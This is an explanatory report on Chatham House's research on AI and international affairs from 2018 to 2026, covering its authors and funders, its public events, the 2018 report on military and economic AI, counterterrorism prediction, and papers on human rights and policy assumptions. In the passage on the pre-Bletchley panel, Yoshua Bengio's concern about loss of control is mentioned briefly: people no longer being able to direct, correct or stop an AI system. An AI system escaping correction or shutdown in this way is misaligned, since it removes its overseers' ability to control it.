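# Chatham House research on AI and international affairs, 2018 to 2025

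## Chatham House and its work on AI

Chatham House, formally the Royal Institute of International Affairs, is an independent policy institute and registered charity in London. Its researchers study war, trade, climate, health and diplomacy, and since 2017 some have also written about artificial intelligence (AI). The institute published its first full report on AI in June 2018. In 2023 and 2024 it published papers on human rights, the assumptions behind AI policy, and global governance, meaning the rules, bodies and agreements through which states and others manage problems across borders. It has also hosted ministers, company executives and computer scientists at public events on AI.

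### The institute and its authors

The idea for Chatham House goes back to the Paris Peace Conference of 1919, where the British diplomat Lionel Curtis argued for a body to study international affairs, according to the institute's *Our history*. The institute was founded in 1920. It has no government subsidy or significant endowment, and members' subscriptions make up a large part of its income, according to its *Impact report 2020–21* (2021).

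Chatham House is best known for the Chatham House Rule, which it adopted in 1927. Participants in a meeting under the Rule may use what they hear, but they may not reveal who said it, whom the speaker works for, or who else was there. Groups all over the world use the Rule, but Chatham House normally holds its own meetings on the record, and public transcripts of its main AI events of 2023 name the speakers.

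Chatham House "does not express opinions of its own", according to both its first AI report, *Artificial Intelligence and International Affairs* by Cummings, Roff and colleagues (2018), and the essay collection *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* by Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues (2024). Both publications state that the authors are responsible for the opinions expressed. Chatham House's *About us* adds that the institute takes no positions on policy issues and that its founding charter protects its freedom from outside influence.

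Chatham House has no official view of AI. Readers can only infer one from its authors, and they need to do so with care because most of those authors worked elsewhere. Three people wrote the main chapters of the 2018 report. Missy Cummings was an engineer at Duke University and a former US Navy pilot. Heather Roff was an Oxford researcher on the ethics of military technology. Kenneth Cukier was a senior editor at *The Economist* who also sat on the institute's Council. Jacob Parakilas and Hannah Bryce, from the two departments behind the report, wrote the introduction and conclusions. Of the ten authors in the 2024 collection, only the editor, Alex Krasodomski, is listed in the author biographies with a staff post at the institute. Introductions, conclusions and the director's forewords come closest to an institutional view, but they also appear under individual names.

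Chatham House's research papers and reports go through internal and external peer review. Its expert comments are short opinion articles on current events, and they are good evidence of little beyond one researcher's view at the time.

### Which departments worked on AI

Chatham House's work on AI began with its security specialists. The International Security Department and the US and the Americas Programme published a paper on AI in warfare in early 2017 and then the 2018 report. Digital Watch, a digital policy observatory, also lists a paper on predictive AI in counter-terrorism and a project on armed drones in its profile of the institute. The institute's account of its work in 2020–21 mentions AI alongside cybersecurity and biosecurity, as one of several emerging technologies with security risks.

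The International Law Programme took up AI later, publishing a paper on AI and human rights in January 2023 by Kate Jones, then an associate fellow there. According to a speaker's biography from the Singapore FinTech Festival, Jones has since become chief executive of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, where British regulators of online services coordinate their work.

Most of the AI papers since then have come from a third team, the Digital Society Initiative, which Marjorie Buchser set up and which is now called the Digital Society Programme. According to a biography for the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's yearly meeting on internet policy, it was the institute's first research programme on technology policy, and Buchser was its executive director from 2018 (IGF (2025), which uses the newer name throughout). The team was most likely founded that year, although the date given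 is for Buchser's post. By March 2021 the Initiative was one of five departments in a joint project on digital cooperation between the EU, the UK and the US, which Cybil Portal's *Strengthening Transatlantic Digital Cooperation* describes.

The name changed from "Initiative" to "Programme" between November 2024 and September 2025. Chatham House (2024) still used "Initiative" as the heading in its November guidance on research topics for a fellowship, while a news release of 12 September 2025 used "Programme". Krasodomski, who worked at the London think tank Demos until 2022, now directs the team, according to Chatham House's *Alex Krasodomski*, and Buchser has stayed on as a consulting fellow. Chatham House's *Digital Society Programme* lists AI governance first among seven research areas, which also include data security and disinformation.

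In September 2025, Chatham House announced a larger reorganisation that combined International Security, International Law, Digital Society and Global Health in a new Global Governance and Security Centre under Samir Puri (Chatham House, 2025). Three of the four had already worked on AI separately. Puri asked the security researchers to study how AI affects nuclear stability, and the Digital Society team to study the role countries of the Global South will play in governing new technologies.

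In October 2023, Olivia O'Sullivan, director of Chatham House's UK in the World Programme, told an audience why an institute of international affairs works on AI. O'Sullivan said that Chatham House was not a technological research centre, but its staff saw technology as "fundamentally geopolitical" and wanted to follow developments that could reshape the global order.

The table gives the main publications up to 2024. It includes one paper not yet mentioned, *Recalibrating assumptions on AI* by Holland Michel (2023).

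| Date | Title | Author | Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* | M. L. Cummings | International Security; US and the Americas |
| June 2018 | *Artificial Intelligence and International Affairs* | Cummings and colleagues | International Security; US and the Americas |
| January 2023 | *AI governance and human rights* | Kate Jones | International Law |
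| April 2023 | *Recalibrating assumptions on AI* | Holland Michel | Digital Society Initiative |
| June 2024 | *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* | Krasodomski and colleagues | Digital Society Initiative |

### Who paid

In their acknowledgements, Cummings and colleagues say the basic funding for the 2018 report came from the institute's own Director's Research and Innovation Fund. Cummings and Roff also thank the sponsors of their wider research. Cummings lists American public bodies, including the National Science Foundation, NASA and several branches of the armed forces. Roff lists the Future of Life Foundation, the government of Canada and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. These sponsors funded research that fed into the chapters but did not commission the chapters themselves.

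Google had a larger part in the later work. In the acknowledgements to the 2024 collection, Krasodomski credits Google Search's support for "global technology work at Chatham House" with making the publication possible, and names no other funder. Two Google employees, Mira Lane and Stacey King, wrote the last essay, and their biographies list their jobs at the company. The collection also includes essays in favour of a publicly owned British AI developer and of open-source AI, so Google's support did not limit contributors to proposals that suit a large private developer.

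Google also works with the institute on a project whose aims Chatham House sets out in *Responsible AI and Society*. The project starts from the premise that people outside the industry often cannot tell whether an AI developer's conduct matches its stated principles, and it is meant to narrow that gap in their knowledge. Chatham House hosts activities on the responsible development of AI and on how AI affects online information, to encourage a lively public debate about what "responsible AI" means in practice. Google and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation co-founded by eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, fund these activities.

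Google is a partner, a funder and one of the developers that the project's question covers. Chatham House's *Principles of independent research, convening and fundraising* (2013), which its Council last revised in October 2024, sets out the institute's rules for such cases. Under these rules, the institute keeps control of its research and events whoever funds them, and refuses money that might constrain its intellectual independence. It aims to find several funders for any project that leads to a report with policy recommendations, and sends policy reports to outside reviewers. It is open about its funding sources and allows donors to stay anonymous only in exceptional circumstances. The Council receives a full list of named donations and a yearly report from managers on how the principles are working.

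The institute made these commitments about itself, and the one on several funders is only an aim. The current wording dates from four months after the 2024 essays, so it is not a precise test of how the institute handled them. Readers can check disclosure, and the record there is good: the project's two funders, the support from Google Search and the two authors' employer are all in print.

### Public events

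The institute's other main activity is convening, which means bringing people together to talk. Its principles include hearing a range of viewpoints and holding speakers to account through debate. The Digital Society team describes its purpose as getting governments and technology companies, which hold different kinds of power, to talk candidly with each other. A speaker's presence at an event shows that the institute thought them worth hearing, but it isn't evidence that anyone there agreed.

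Chatham House's *The London Conference 2018* (2018) lists a session called "Artificial intelligence: Developing responses" on 21 June 2018, a week after the first report. The two-day meeting was mostly about great-power rivalry, trade and the state of democracy. By 2023, AI could draw an audience for an event of its own.

On 28 June 2023 Chatham House's director, Bronwen Maddox, chaired a discussion of Britain's role in governing AI, held in partnership with Microsoft and the Tony Blair Institute. The speakers were Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; Tony Blair, the former prime minister; and Martha Lane Fox, a technology entrepreneur and member of the House of Lords. Ebrahimi (2023) covered the event for the newspaper *The National* in *Governments and businesses must get to grips with AI, Tony Blair warns*. According to Chatham House's transcript, Smith compared AI to the printing press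 and Blair compared it to the industrial revolution. Lane Fox said it had taken her 40 minutes to turn everything she had put on the web into a podcast in her own voice, but that the results were awful when she asked a chatbot for a joke about the three panellists. Blair wanted governments to start by reorganising themselves, with the new British taskforce on AI models reporting directly to the prime minister. Smith wanted them to start with a system of safety testing, possibly with licences, like the one for aircraft.

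On 11 October 2023, Chatham House, the office of the UN youth envoy and Google ran a workshop at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) on how communities can take part in governing AI. Yasmin Afina of Chatham House moderated. One of the four speakers was Kathleen Siminyu, who works on language technology for African languages and later wrote one of the 2024 essays. The organisers tried Pol.is, a web tool for group deliberation, so that people online could take part alongside those in the room. The session's report, on the IGF website, concluded that individual rights are not enough to deal with AI's benefits and harms, because AI also affects groups and the relations between them.

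Later that month, a week before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, O'Sullivan chaired a panel on what the summit could achieve. The summit was to deal with "frontier" risks, those from the most advanced AI models. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and winner of the Turing Award, spoke about cyberattacks, chemical weapons and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. He wanted governments to start with small, quick steps, such as a register of the largest models. Francine Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, found the summit's focus too narrow because algorithms already in daily use also do harm. Jean Innes, head of the Alan Turing Institute, worried that so much talk of risk would put people off using the technology at all. The BBC's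 technology editor, Zoe Kleinman, thought it "would be mad to leave China out". Katie O'Donovan of Google UK could not see how a summit would succeed without the companies. There is less open conflict in Chatham House's transcript than this summary suggests, and Bennett expected that she and Bengio would want much the same outcomes.

### Some terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any mental task a human can. The 2018 report's summary describes AGI as a system that works on a level comparable to a human brain, while Parakilas and Bryce define it in their introduction by whether it could carry out any "cognitive or operational task" that now needs human intelligence. The second definition is easier to test because it concerns what a system does rather than its resemblance to a brain. AGI often comes up together with existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human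 extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe.

Generative AI produces text, images or computer code on request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. The AI that ordinary people used in 2018 mostly did one job each, such as translating a page or finding a cheap flight. Lane Fox argued in June 2023 that anyone could now try a far more general system for themselves, and that people in charge had a duty to do so.

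An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human deciding each time. A drone whose pilot chooses its targets from another country is remotely operated, not autonomous, no matter how much software it carries.

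## The 2018 report and the military research that followed

Cummings and colleagues wrote the 2018 report, subtitled *Disruption Anticipated*, to show policymakers how AI might affect war, humanitarian work and the economy over the following 10 to 15 years. That period ends between 2028 and 2033, so readers can already check many of the forecasts.

### Three roles for AI

In their introduction, Parakilas and Bryce sort the uses of AI in international politics into three roles. In an analytical role, a system searches large amounts of data for patterns. Their example is a program that monitors the sensors used to verify an arms control treaty, which human specialists would find tedious. It would raise many false alarms at first but improve as specialists corrected it. In a predictive role, a system forecasts events, such as the position another government will take in a negotiation. This is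 harder because the other side may have forecasting software too. In an operational role, a system acts in the physical world, as a driverless lorry or an autonomous weapon does. Analytical systems were already in use, and the editors expected operational ones to take longest.

Parakilas and Bryce expected people to stay at the top in all of these roles, working with machines in "centaurs", teams in which a machine processes the data and a person checks the results. They thought the weak point would be the link between the two. In May 2016 a Tesla in self-driving mode hit the side of a lorry at full speed because its sensors could not tell the white trailer from the sky. The driver, who was supposed to be supervising, died, and investigators held him ultimately responsible. Parakilas and Bryce feared that in larger systems, with more at stake, nobody would be clearly responsible.

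The 2018 report says AGI will probably take "decades, or perhaps centuries" to develop. It cites no survey or study for this estimate, although much of its argument depends on it. It argues that if AGI is that far off, talk of dramatic change distracts from slower changes that can shift power just as much. The report also expects most weapons to change gradually. An autonomous strike aircraft could stay up longer than a piloted one and would be easier to risk, but it would be less flexible and would make an air force only slightly stronger in the near term. The report makes one exception, for cyberweapons that learn.

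### Cummings on autonomous weapons

An earlier version of the military chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (Cummings 2017), appeared 17 months before the full report and made the same argument in nearly the same words. The chapter begins with the difference between automated and autonomous systems. An automated system follows fixed "if this, then that" rules, so the same input always produces the same output unless something breaks. An autonomous system works with probabilities. It builds and updates a model of its surroundings from cameras, radar and other sensors, then estimates the best action, so it may respond differently to the same input.

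How well an autonomous system works depends on how good its model is. A drone flying a route needs little more than a map of obstacles and no-fly zones, with radar to update it. A driverless car has to track every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian nearby and predict where each will be in a few seconds. By this definition, most military drones of the time were remotely operated or automated rather than autonomous, even those that could take off, photograph a target and fly home.

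Cummings then borrows a scheme that J. Rasmussen published in 1983, which divides human behaviour into skills, rules and knowledge, and adds expertise as a fourth level. Her examples come from flying:

- **Skills:** a pilot reads the instruments and adjusts the controls to keep the aircraft steady.
- **Rules:** a fire light comes on, and the pilot looks up the right procedure in the manual.
- **Knowledge:** no procedure quite fits. In 2009 the captain of a US Airways flight lost both engines after leaving New York, had to picture what the aircraft could still do, and landed on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived.
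- **Expertise:** a person makes a fast judgement, partly by intuition, when uncertainty is greatest. Cummings gives the release of a weapon as an example.

Uncertainty rises at each level, and machines perform worse relative to people. Skill-based tasks are the easiest to automate because constant feedback lets a computer correct its errors mathematically. Rule-based tasks are also good candidates. At higher levels, a machine may be unable to work out which rules apply.

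Cummings applied this to two missions. In the first, a drone attacks a fixed target on a military installation. Planners can supply the target's position, so the machine mostly has to navigate. She thought this would probably succeed, and noted that many countries already had missiles that could do it. In the second, the drone attacks one particular person. It has to recognise that person from live images and judge that its weapon will kill nobody else nearby. In both 2017 and 2018, she said a machine could not do this. She wrote that letting a machine decide when a target met the criteria for firing was "still several years away".

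Part of her evidence came from image recognition. One well-known algorithm named objects correctly 15.8 per cent of the time when choosing from some 22,000 categories, and others managed 60 to 70 per cent with 1,000 categories. Those results, from 2012 and 2014, were already old for this field. The 2018 version has a stronger example, the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, that March after a self-driving car failed to detect her in reportedly near-ideal conditions.

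The rest of the chapter covers research spending and the competition for engineers. Between 2014 and 2016, aerospace and defence companies spent about 15 per cent as much on research and development worldwide as the information and communication sector did. Car makers spent three times as much as the defence sector. Engineers moved to the better-funded commercial companies. Uber hired 40 roboticists from a centre at Carnegie Mellon University in 2015, and Google bought Boston Dynamics, once the leading American military robotics company, to develop domestic robots. Cummings worried that defence companies would be left without the people to build and test weapons safely, and that armed forces might then have to lease AI from Google, Amazon or Facebook. Her spending figures cover all research in each sector, so they are only a rough guide to spending on AI.

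She also blamed the armed forces, which preferred crewed aircraft. An F-22 fighter cost $68,362 an hour to fly and a Predator drone $3,679, and she said the Predator could do most of the same core jobs except air-to-air combat. Air-to-air combat is a large exception for a fighter, and the Predator was remotely operated, so the comparison is weak evidence for autonomy. The US Navy's X-47 is a better example. It was meant to become an autonomous fighter-bomber and did well in trials at sea, but the navy decided to make it a refuelling tanker.

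### Whether to ban them

The growth of the commercial market made Cummings doubt that a ban on autonomous weapons would work. The software that guides a missile will probably look much like the software that guides a delivery drone, so a ban on one could affect the other. A treaty would also have to settle whether the "weapon" is the missile or the drone that carries it. She understood why people wanted a ban, but thought it more urgent to ask whether defence companies could build even semi-autonomous systems safely.

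In their conclusions, Parakilas and Bryce write that moving towards a ban "could be a useful strategy for policymakers at this time". They reason that arguments about "killer robots" were crowding out discussion of everything else AI might do, and that settling the question could make room for it. They then repeat, without answering, Cummings's objection that private companies would go on developing the technology anyway. An incomplete ban might still do some good, but it is hard to see how it would end the argument. None of the report's six recommendations mentions a ban.

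### Roff, Cukier and the recommendations

Roff wrote about human security, which puts the safety of people before that of states. She thought AI could help aid agencies and the UN foresee, plan for and respond to crises. One of her examples was EMBERS, a system that read news, social media and restaurant bookings. Its developers said it had forecast major events up to eight days ahead with 94 per cent accuracy. Another was peacekeeping, where the UN needed six to 12 months to get a new mission into the field. Planning software could shorten the logistics, but she said the main causes of the delay were politics inside the organisation and a lack of money, which software would not fix. She was more cautious about fairness. An American program for predicting reoffending had misjudged black defendants, and aid agencies were collecting refugees' fingerprints with little guidance on protecting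 the data.

Cukier expected AI to produce a great deal of wealth without spreading it more evenly. Much of his chapter is about jobs. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford had found 47 per cent of American jobs susceptible to automation, while a study for the OECD put the average across its mostly rich member countries at 9 per cent. Much of the gap arose because the OECD study looked at the tasks within each job, and most jobs include some that a machine can't do. Cukier leaned towards the optimists on employment but thought wages might suffer. He was more worried about poor countries, which have usually grown by exporting goods made with cheap labour and might no longer be able to if robots in rich countries did the work for less. Even so, he saw a good chance that the economic balance between nations would stay much the same.

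The editors ended with six recommendations:

- Countries should train their own AI experts, so that expertise is not concentrated in the US and China.
- Governments, companies and foundations should pay for humanitarian AI, which is unlikely to make a quick profit.
- People outside the technical professions should learn what AI can and cannot do.
- Public and private developers should work closely together, above all in defence.
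- Policymakers and engineers should write clear codes of practice together.
- Developers and regulators should pay particular attention to how people and machines exchange information.

### Prediction, surveillance and targeting

The institute's next long study, *Artificial Intelligence Prediction and Counterterrorism* (McKendrick, 2019), covered the predictive role of AI. McKendrick argued that democratic states could legitimately use AI to look for terrorists if they met certain conditions. Security services already depend on prediction, because they try to stop attacks before they happen. Traditionally they start from a known suspect and work outwards. With AI, they can start from the routine activity of a whole population and look for people nobody suspects. She defended this approach on the grounds that better predictions would let the state closely monitor fewer people.

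McKendrick's most useful example is an American program called SKYNET, which she knew from leaked documents. It reportedly analysed phone records from 55 million users in Pakistan, looking for people who used their phones as known terrorist couriers did. It wrongly flagged only 0.008 per cent of people, but that is about 4,400 of the 55 million users, and McKendrick puts it at some 15,000 when scaled up to Pakistan's whole population. To get the error rate that low, the program also had to miss half of the known couriers. If there had been 100 couriers among the 55 million users, it would have found 50 of them, and only about one flagged person in 90 would have been a courier.

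Terrorists are so rare that almost any test for them has this problem. McKendrick concluded that SKYNET didn't work by itself, and that the cases she had found suggested what was possible but didn't prove it. This usefully corrects the 2018 report, in which Roff gives the 94 per cent figure for EMBERS without a false-alarm rate.

McKendrick's conditions follow from these numbers. Developers would have to test a model before anyone used it, measuring how many real cases it caught and how many false alarms it raised. Software would do the first search, so that no official read the records of people it passed over. A flag would only be a reason for a person to look more closely, and someone who understood the model's limits would make any decision to act. She wanted governments, rather than the companies that held the data, to be responsible for the system, and she thought governments could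 publish performance figures without revealing their methods.

She acknowledged the risks. New York's police installed a network of 3,000 cameras and number-plate readers to counter terrorism, but there were very few examples of them using it for that. People who think a machine is always watching may also become afraid to speak or meet freely, though she found the evidence on this inconclusive. And the whole idea might fail because nobody can predict terrorism accurately enough.

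Others have stressed the dangers more. ICCT, a counterterrorism research centre in The Hague, published a critique of programs that identify individuals as threats to national security. It examines the problems these programs pose for human rights and the rule of law, and refers mockingly to the "almost 'magical' power" that states see in them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is closer to McKendrick's position. It predicts that AI will strengthen both extremists and the states that pursue them, often at substantial risk to privacy, and recommends safeguards and regulatory oversight.

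Chatham House then published shorter pieces on AI, including Yasmin Afina's *Intelligence is Dead: Long Live Artificial Intelligence* in July 2022. By 2026 its military work had moved on to targeting. *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare*, an expert comment published on 27 March 2026, responded to a strike on a girls' school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February, which Iran says killed at least 168 people. Nobody has confirmed whether AI played a part in the strike. The American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed that his forces used AI to sift data, which cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, and said that humans would always make the final decision to shoot.

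Cummings had asked whether a machine could decide to fire. The 2026 comment discusses the risk that people who still make that decision will rely too much on a machine's list of targets. In it, Chatham House says that a binding international agreement is unlikely soon, and that armed forces have their own reasons to write rules, since fewer mistakes mean fewer dead civilians. Chatham House also welcomes a UN resolution of December 2025 that encourages states, companies and others to discuss military AI.

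### The forecasts in 2026

The editors were right about centaurs, or human-machine teams, as AI has spread through armed forces mainly as an aid to people who choose targets. According to Chatham House, Ukraine's deputy defence minister said in 2025 that AI was analysing more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month, and Israel reportedly used AI to help find targets in Gaza. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), a policy brief, likewise describes soldiers working with AI more often without being replaced by it, and warns that this could profoundly change how far people really make the choices.

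Speed makes the problem worse. American forces struck thousands of targets in Iran within days, according to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, published by RUSI, a London defence institute. Even if a person approves every strike, as Admiral Cooper says, that person may have very little time to think about each one. Parakilas and Bryce saw in 2018 that responsibility could get lost in such a team, and no public evidence shows that armed forces have solved this.

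The easier of Cummings's two missions turned out not to need AI. In *AI, Drones and the War in Iran*, a Council on Foreign Relations discussion, one speaker described an Iranian drone attack on hotels in Dubai that relied on accurate coordinates. It is harder to establish from public evidence whether a machine can now carry out the other mission, finding one person and being sure of killing nobody else. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) still lists mistaken targets in unfamiliar conditions among the risks of AI weapons, though it is a position paper, not a field test. Cummings's broader claim that such algorithms "cannot generalize" beyond the variables their designers chose has held up poorly, since large language models now do many kinds of work that nobody specifically designed them for.

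Her best forecast was that armed forces would come to depend on commercial AI. The Pentagon's Project Maven, which began as a way to analyse drone footage, shows how this happened. Google worked on the project at first. After employees demanded that the company cancel it and promise never to build "warfare technology", Google let the contract lapse but kept working with the military in other areas, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. The data company Palantir now supplies the Maven Smart System, and NATO bought a version in 2025. According to RUSI, the American version reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude in the Iran war.

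Cummings was less prepared for suppliers who set conditions. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, recounts that Anthropic refused to license its models for mass domestic surveillance, or for fully autonomous lethal weapons until they were reliable enough. The Pentagon blacklisted the company and signed a deal with OpenAI the same day. It was given six months to remove Anthropic's models. Elon Musk's company xAI is also supplying a model. In 2017 Cummings had noted that Google kept its distance from military contracts, which hinted that companies might refuse some work, but the sentence is missing from the 2018 version. The Pentagon's quick switch suggests that one company's refusal has limited effect while others are willing to sell.

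States have not agreed to the ban that Parakilas and Bryce thought useful, but the wider discussion they hoped it would allow has started anyway. States have discussed autonomous weapons for a decade, mostly in Geneva, and in 2025 the UN General Assembly opened a second set of talks in New York, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Since 2023 governments have also paid more attention to AI in planning, intelligence and targeting, largely because of its reported use in Gaza and Ukraine.

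The report's AGI forecast looks much too slow. The news site Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* that on 25 November 2026 Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent, with a provisional estimate of 65 per cent. Minimal AGI is a lower bar than the editors' "any cognitive or operational task", and other researchers expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 27 November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. That would be 22 years after the report, so "decades" might just be correct, but "centuries" is now very hard to defend. If Legg is right, minimal AGI will arrive before even the shortest end of the report's 10 to 15 years, and policymakers who took its advice will have had less time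 to prepare than they thought.

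## The papers of 2023: human rights, doubts about AI and the nuclear comparison

Chatham House published two long papers on AI within five months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but neither was a response to it. Kate Jones's *AI governance and human rights* (2023) came out on 10 January and does not mention ChatGPT. Jones had discussed the subject with experts in Geneva and London in May and June 2022. Arthur Holland Michel's paper on the assumptions behind AI policy followed in April. He had held his expert roundtable in March 2022, and the paper mentions ChatGPT only in passing. The institute responded to the release in two short comments, in June and October 2023, which deal with the fear of catastrophe that spread after it and contain little about the chatbot itself.

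### Human rights law as a baseline

By 2022 companies, governments and campaign groups had written more than 165 sets of guidelines for ethical AI. Jones thought they had caused more confusion than clarity. The guidelines share themes such as transparency and reducing bias but define them differently, so companies do not know what standard to meet and people refused a loan by a computer do not know what to expect. Companies can write principles to suit themselves, and no court will enforce them. Jones quotes Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extreme poverty, who said that in an argument about ethics "it's mine against yours".

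Human rights law, by contrast, already exists. Every state has joined at least some of the main treaties, and courts and UN bodies have spent some 70 years working out what they mean. Jones also doubted that rival powers could agree on anything new. She wanted human rights to be the minimum, with the principles of AI ethics added on top.

The law also has a method for cases where values conflict. A court asks whether someone has interfered with a right, then whether the interference was lawful, and then whether it was necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim, such as public safety. Jones applies this test to facial recognition, which many campaigners say always breaches human rights. She takes their claim as shorthand for an objection to the usual systems, which collect and keep the faces of everyone who passes. She thinks the law would allow a properly limited system where there was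 a good security reason for it.

Jones found that the people who write AI principles mostly ignore human rights law. In a review of 36 prominent sets of principles, 23 mentioned human rights and only five used them as a framework. Of more than 180 papers at a leading 2022 conference on fairness in computing, three mentioned human rights in their abstracts. Jones blames this partly on myths, such as the idea that human rights hold back innovation. She argues that most innovators want clear rules that also bind their competitors. This is plausible, but she cites no evidence for it.

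Jones bases the content of the rules on privacy, equality, autonomy and fair decision-making, together with economic and social rights. One of her examples is an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It used past spending as a measure of illness, and because hospitals had spent less on black patients, it referred fewer of them. Her discussion of autonomy is the most relevant to chatbots. She was worried about AI that reads or imitates emotion to influence people, and she saw that data protection law might not cover it. For example, a billboard can change its advertisement according to the reactions of passers-by without recording who they are. The rights to freedom of thought and opinion might cover such cases, but courts had hardly explored those rights.

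Jones argued that governments were not free to wait and see how AI develops, because they already had a duty to protect people from abuses by companies. They should regulate AI and check the systems they buy. Companies should look for harms, reduce them and report on them for as long as a system is in use. She thought that corporate reviews often covered only bias and privacy, stayed secret and ended when the product was launched. Outside checks can find many problems. When the Dutch national auditor examined nine government algorithms in 2022, six failed.

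Jones gives remedies their own chapter because many sets of principles leave them out. She wanted it to be clear whether the developer or the buyer of a system is responsible for it. She also wanted people to be able to find out how an AI system contributed to a decision about them, and to complain. AI can do a little harm to each of a very large number of people, few of whom will go to court, so she wanted groups to be able to challenge a whole system.

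Some courts had already acted. In February 2020 a Dutch court stopped the government from using SyRI, a program that scored benefit claimants for fraud risk. In August 2020 the English Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police's use of facial recognition, partly because the force had not done enough to check the software for racial or gender bias. The force later resumed some uses of it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a computer's estimate of whether a defendant would reoffend, as long as the estimate did not decide the sentence.

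These cases show that judges can apply existing law to AI, but nearly all concern public bodies. The only ruling against a company on Jones's list came from a Finnish tribunal, which found that a lender had discriminated by judging an applicant on statistics about other people. Her argument is weaker for companies. The UN's guiding principles of 2011 say that businesses should respect human rights, but the principles are not a treaty, and nobody can sue a company under them. Where national law adds no duty, a company's human rights policy is almost as voluntary as its ethics policy. For this reason, Jones wanted regulation as well as better corporate practices.

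She repeated her case in February 2023 in the Carnegie Council's *Human Rights Should be at the Heart of AI and Technology Governance*, where she complained that the ethics debate has no clear guiding principle. Europe has since moved towards her position. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires public bodies and some companies to assess the effect of high-risk systems on fundamental rights, and the Council of Europe adopted a treaty on AI and human rights that year. Britain has been slower. A 2025 inquiry, which Mestre, Iusmen and colleagues answered in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI Written Evidence*, still had to ask how AI affects people's access to effective remedies.

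### Holland Michel's four assumptions

Holland Michel welcomed efforts like Jones's to base AI ethics on human rights, but he mainly studied the beliefs that governments started from. He read national AI strategies, draft laws and technical research, and collected more opinions at the online roundtable on 2 March 2022. He quotes strategies from Ireland, Poland, Saudi Arabia and many other countries, which can show that a belief appears in official policy. He does not say how many strategies he read or how many shared each belief, so readers cannot tell how common each belief is.

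He first disputed the belief that AI is intelligent and could in time do anything a person can. He argued that it had only imitated "narrow facets of human intelligence in certain narrow tasks", and might remain useless for some purposes for many years. He pointed to self-driving cars that failed in unfamiliar conditions, disappointing medical systems, and language models that made unpredictable mistakes. He thought that overconfidence led governments to give hoped-for benefits the same weight as proven harms. Poland had proposed to require AI in other strategic investments that used public money. He warned that poor countries might overspend on AI and neglect sanitation and public health.

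Holland Michel also argued that data has to suit the task. Governments believed that more data meant better AI, and many planned large national data stores, but a diagnostic system that learns from one hospital's records may do worse at another. Data that suits a task can also stop suiting it as the population changes. Collecting data creates risks that remain even if the AI never works. A new government can remove privacy controls or outlaw something that was legal when the data was collected, such as abortion. Microsoft took down a public collection of photographs of more than 100,000 people after it emerged that surveillance companies had used it, but nobody can recall the copies of a dataset once they have spread.

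Holland Michel also questioned the common belief that countries are in a race and must develop and use AI faster than their rivals. He accepted that being first can benefit a company, but argued that having more AI does not guarantee a country an advantage, and that fear of falling behind becomes an argument for exempting developers from safety rules. He was scathing about the league tables that governments use to follow the race. One gave equal weight to whether a country had an AI strategy and how many of its people used the internet. Poland aimed to reach the top ten of such an index.

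The last belief was that developers can build ethics into AI. Holland Michel thought they could reduce bias but not remove it, and that no amount of testing would find every way a system might fail. He also argued that the organisation matters as much as the software. A secretive company is unlikely to make accountable AI, and a state that criminalises homosexuality is badly placed to make its public systems fair.

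He therefore recommended that policymakers say when they are relying on an assumption, ask whose interests it serves, look for alternatives and plan for the worst outcome. He also wanted measures of a country's readiness for AI to include press freedom, the rule of law and economic equality. His most useful proposal was that someone, perhaps an independent body, assess the risks and benefits of a government AI system before it is built. The assessors would ask whether the organisation was fit to run the system and whether a solution without AI would do the same job with less risk. They could not count any benefit that depended on a technical breakthrough not yet made.

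### What AI could do by 2026

"Narrow facets" was a reasonable description of most AI in use when Holland Michel held his roundtable, but it no longer is. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's general-purpose AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The newsletter Understanding AI reported the result that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

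The Remote Labor Index is a better test of breadth than mathematics, which is only one field and has answers that computers can check. It gives AI agents real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, product design and video animation, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). A system that can do two-fifths of such varied work is not narrow, although it still falls short on most of the projects.

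Holland Michel was more convincing when he said that success at games or writing does not prove that AI will work in the physical world or where lives are at stake. Success in mathematics does not prove it either. Each use needs its own evidence, and some uses now have good evidence. Gommers and colleagues (January 2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, reported a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, against 73.8 per cent for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms.

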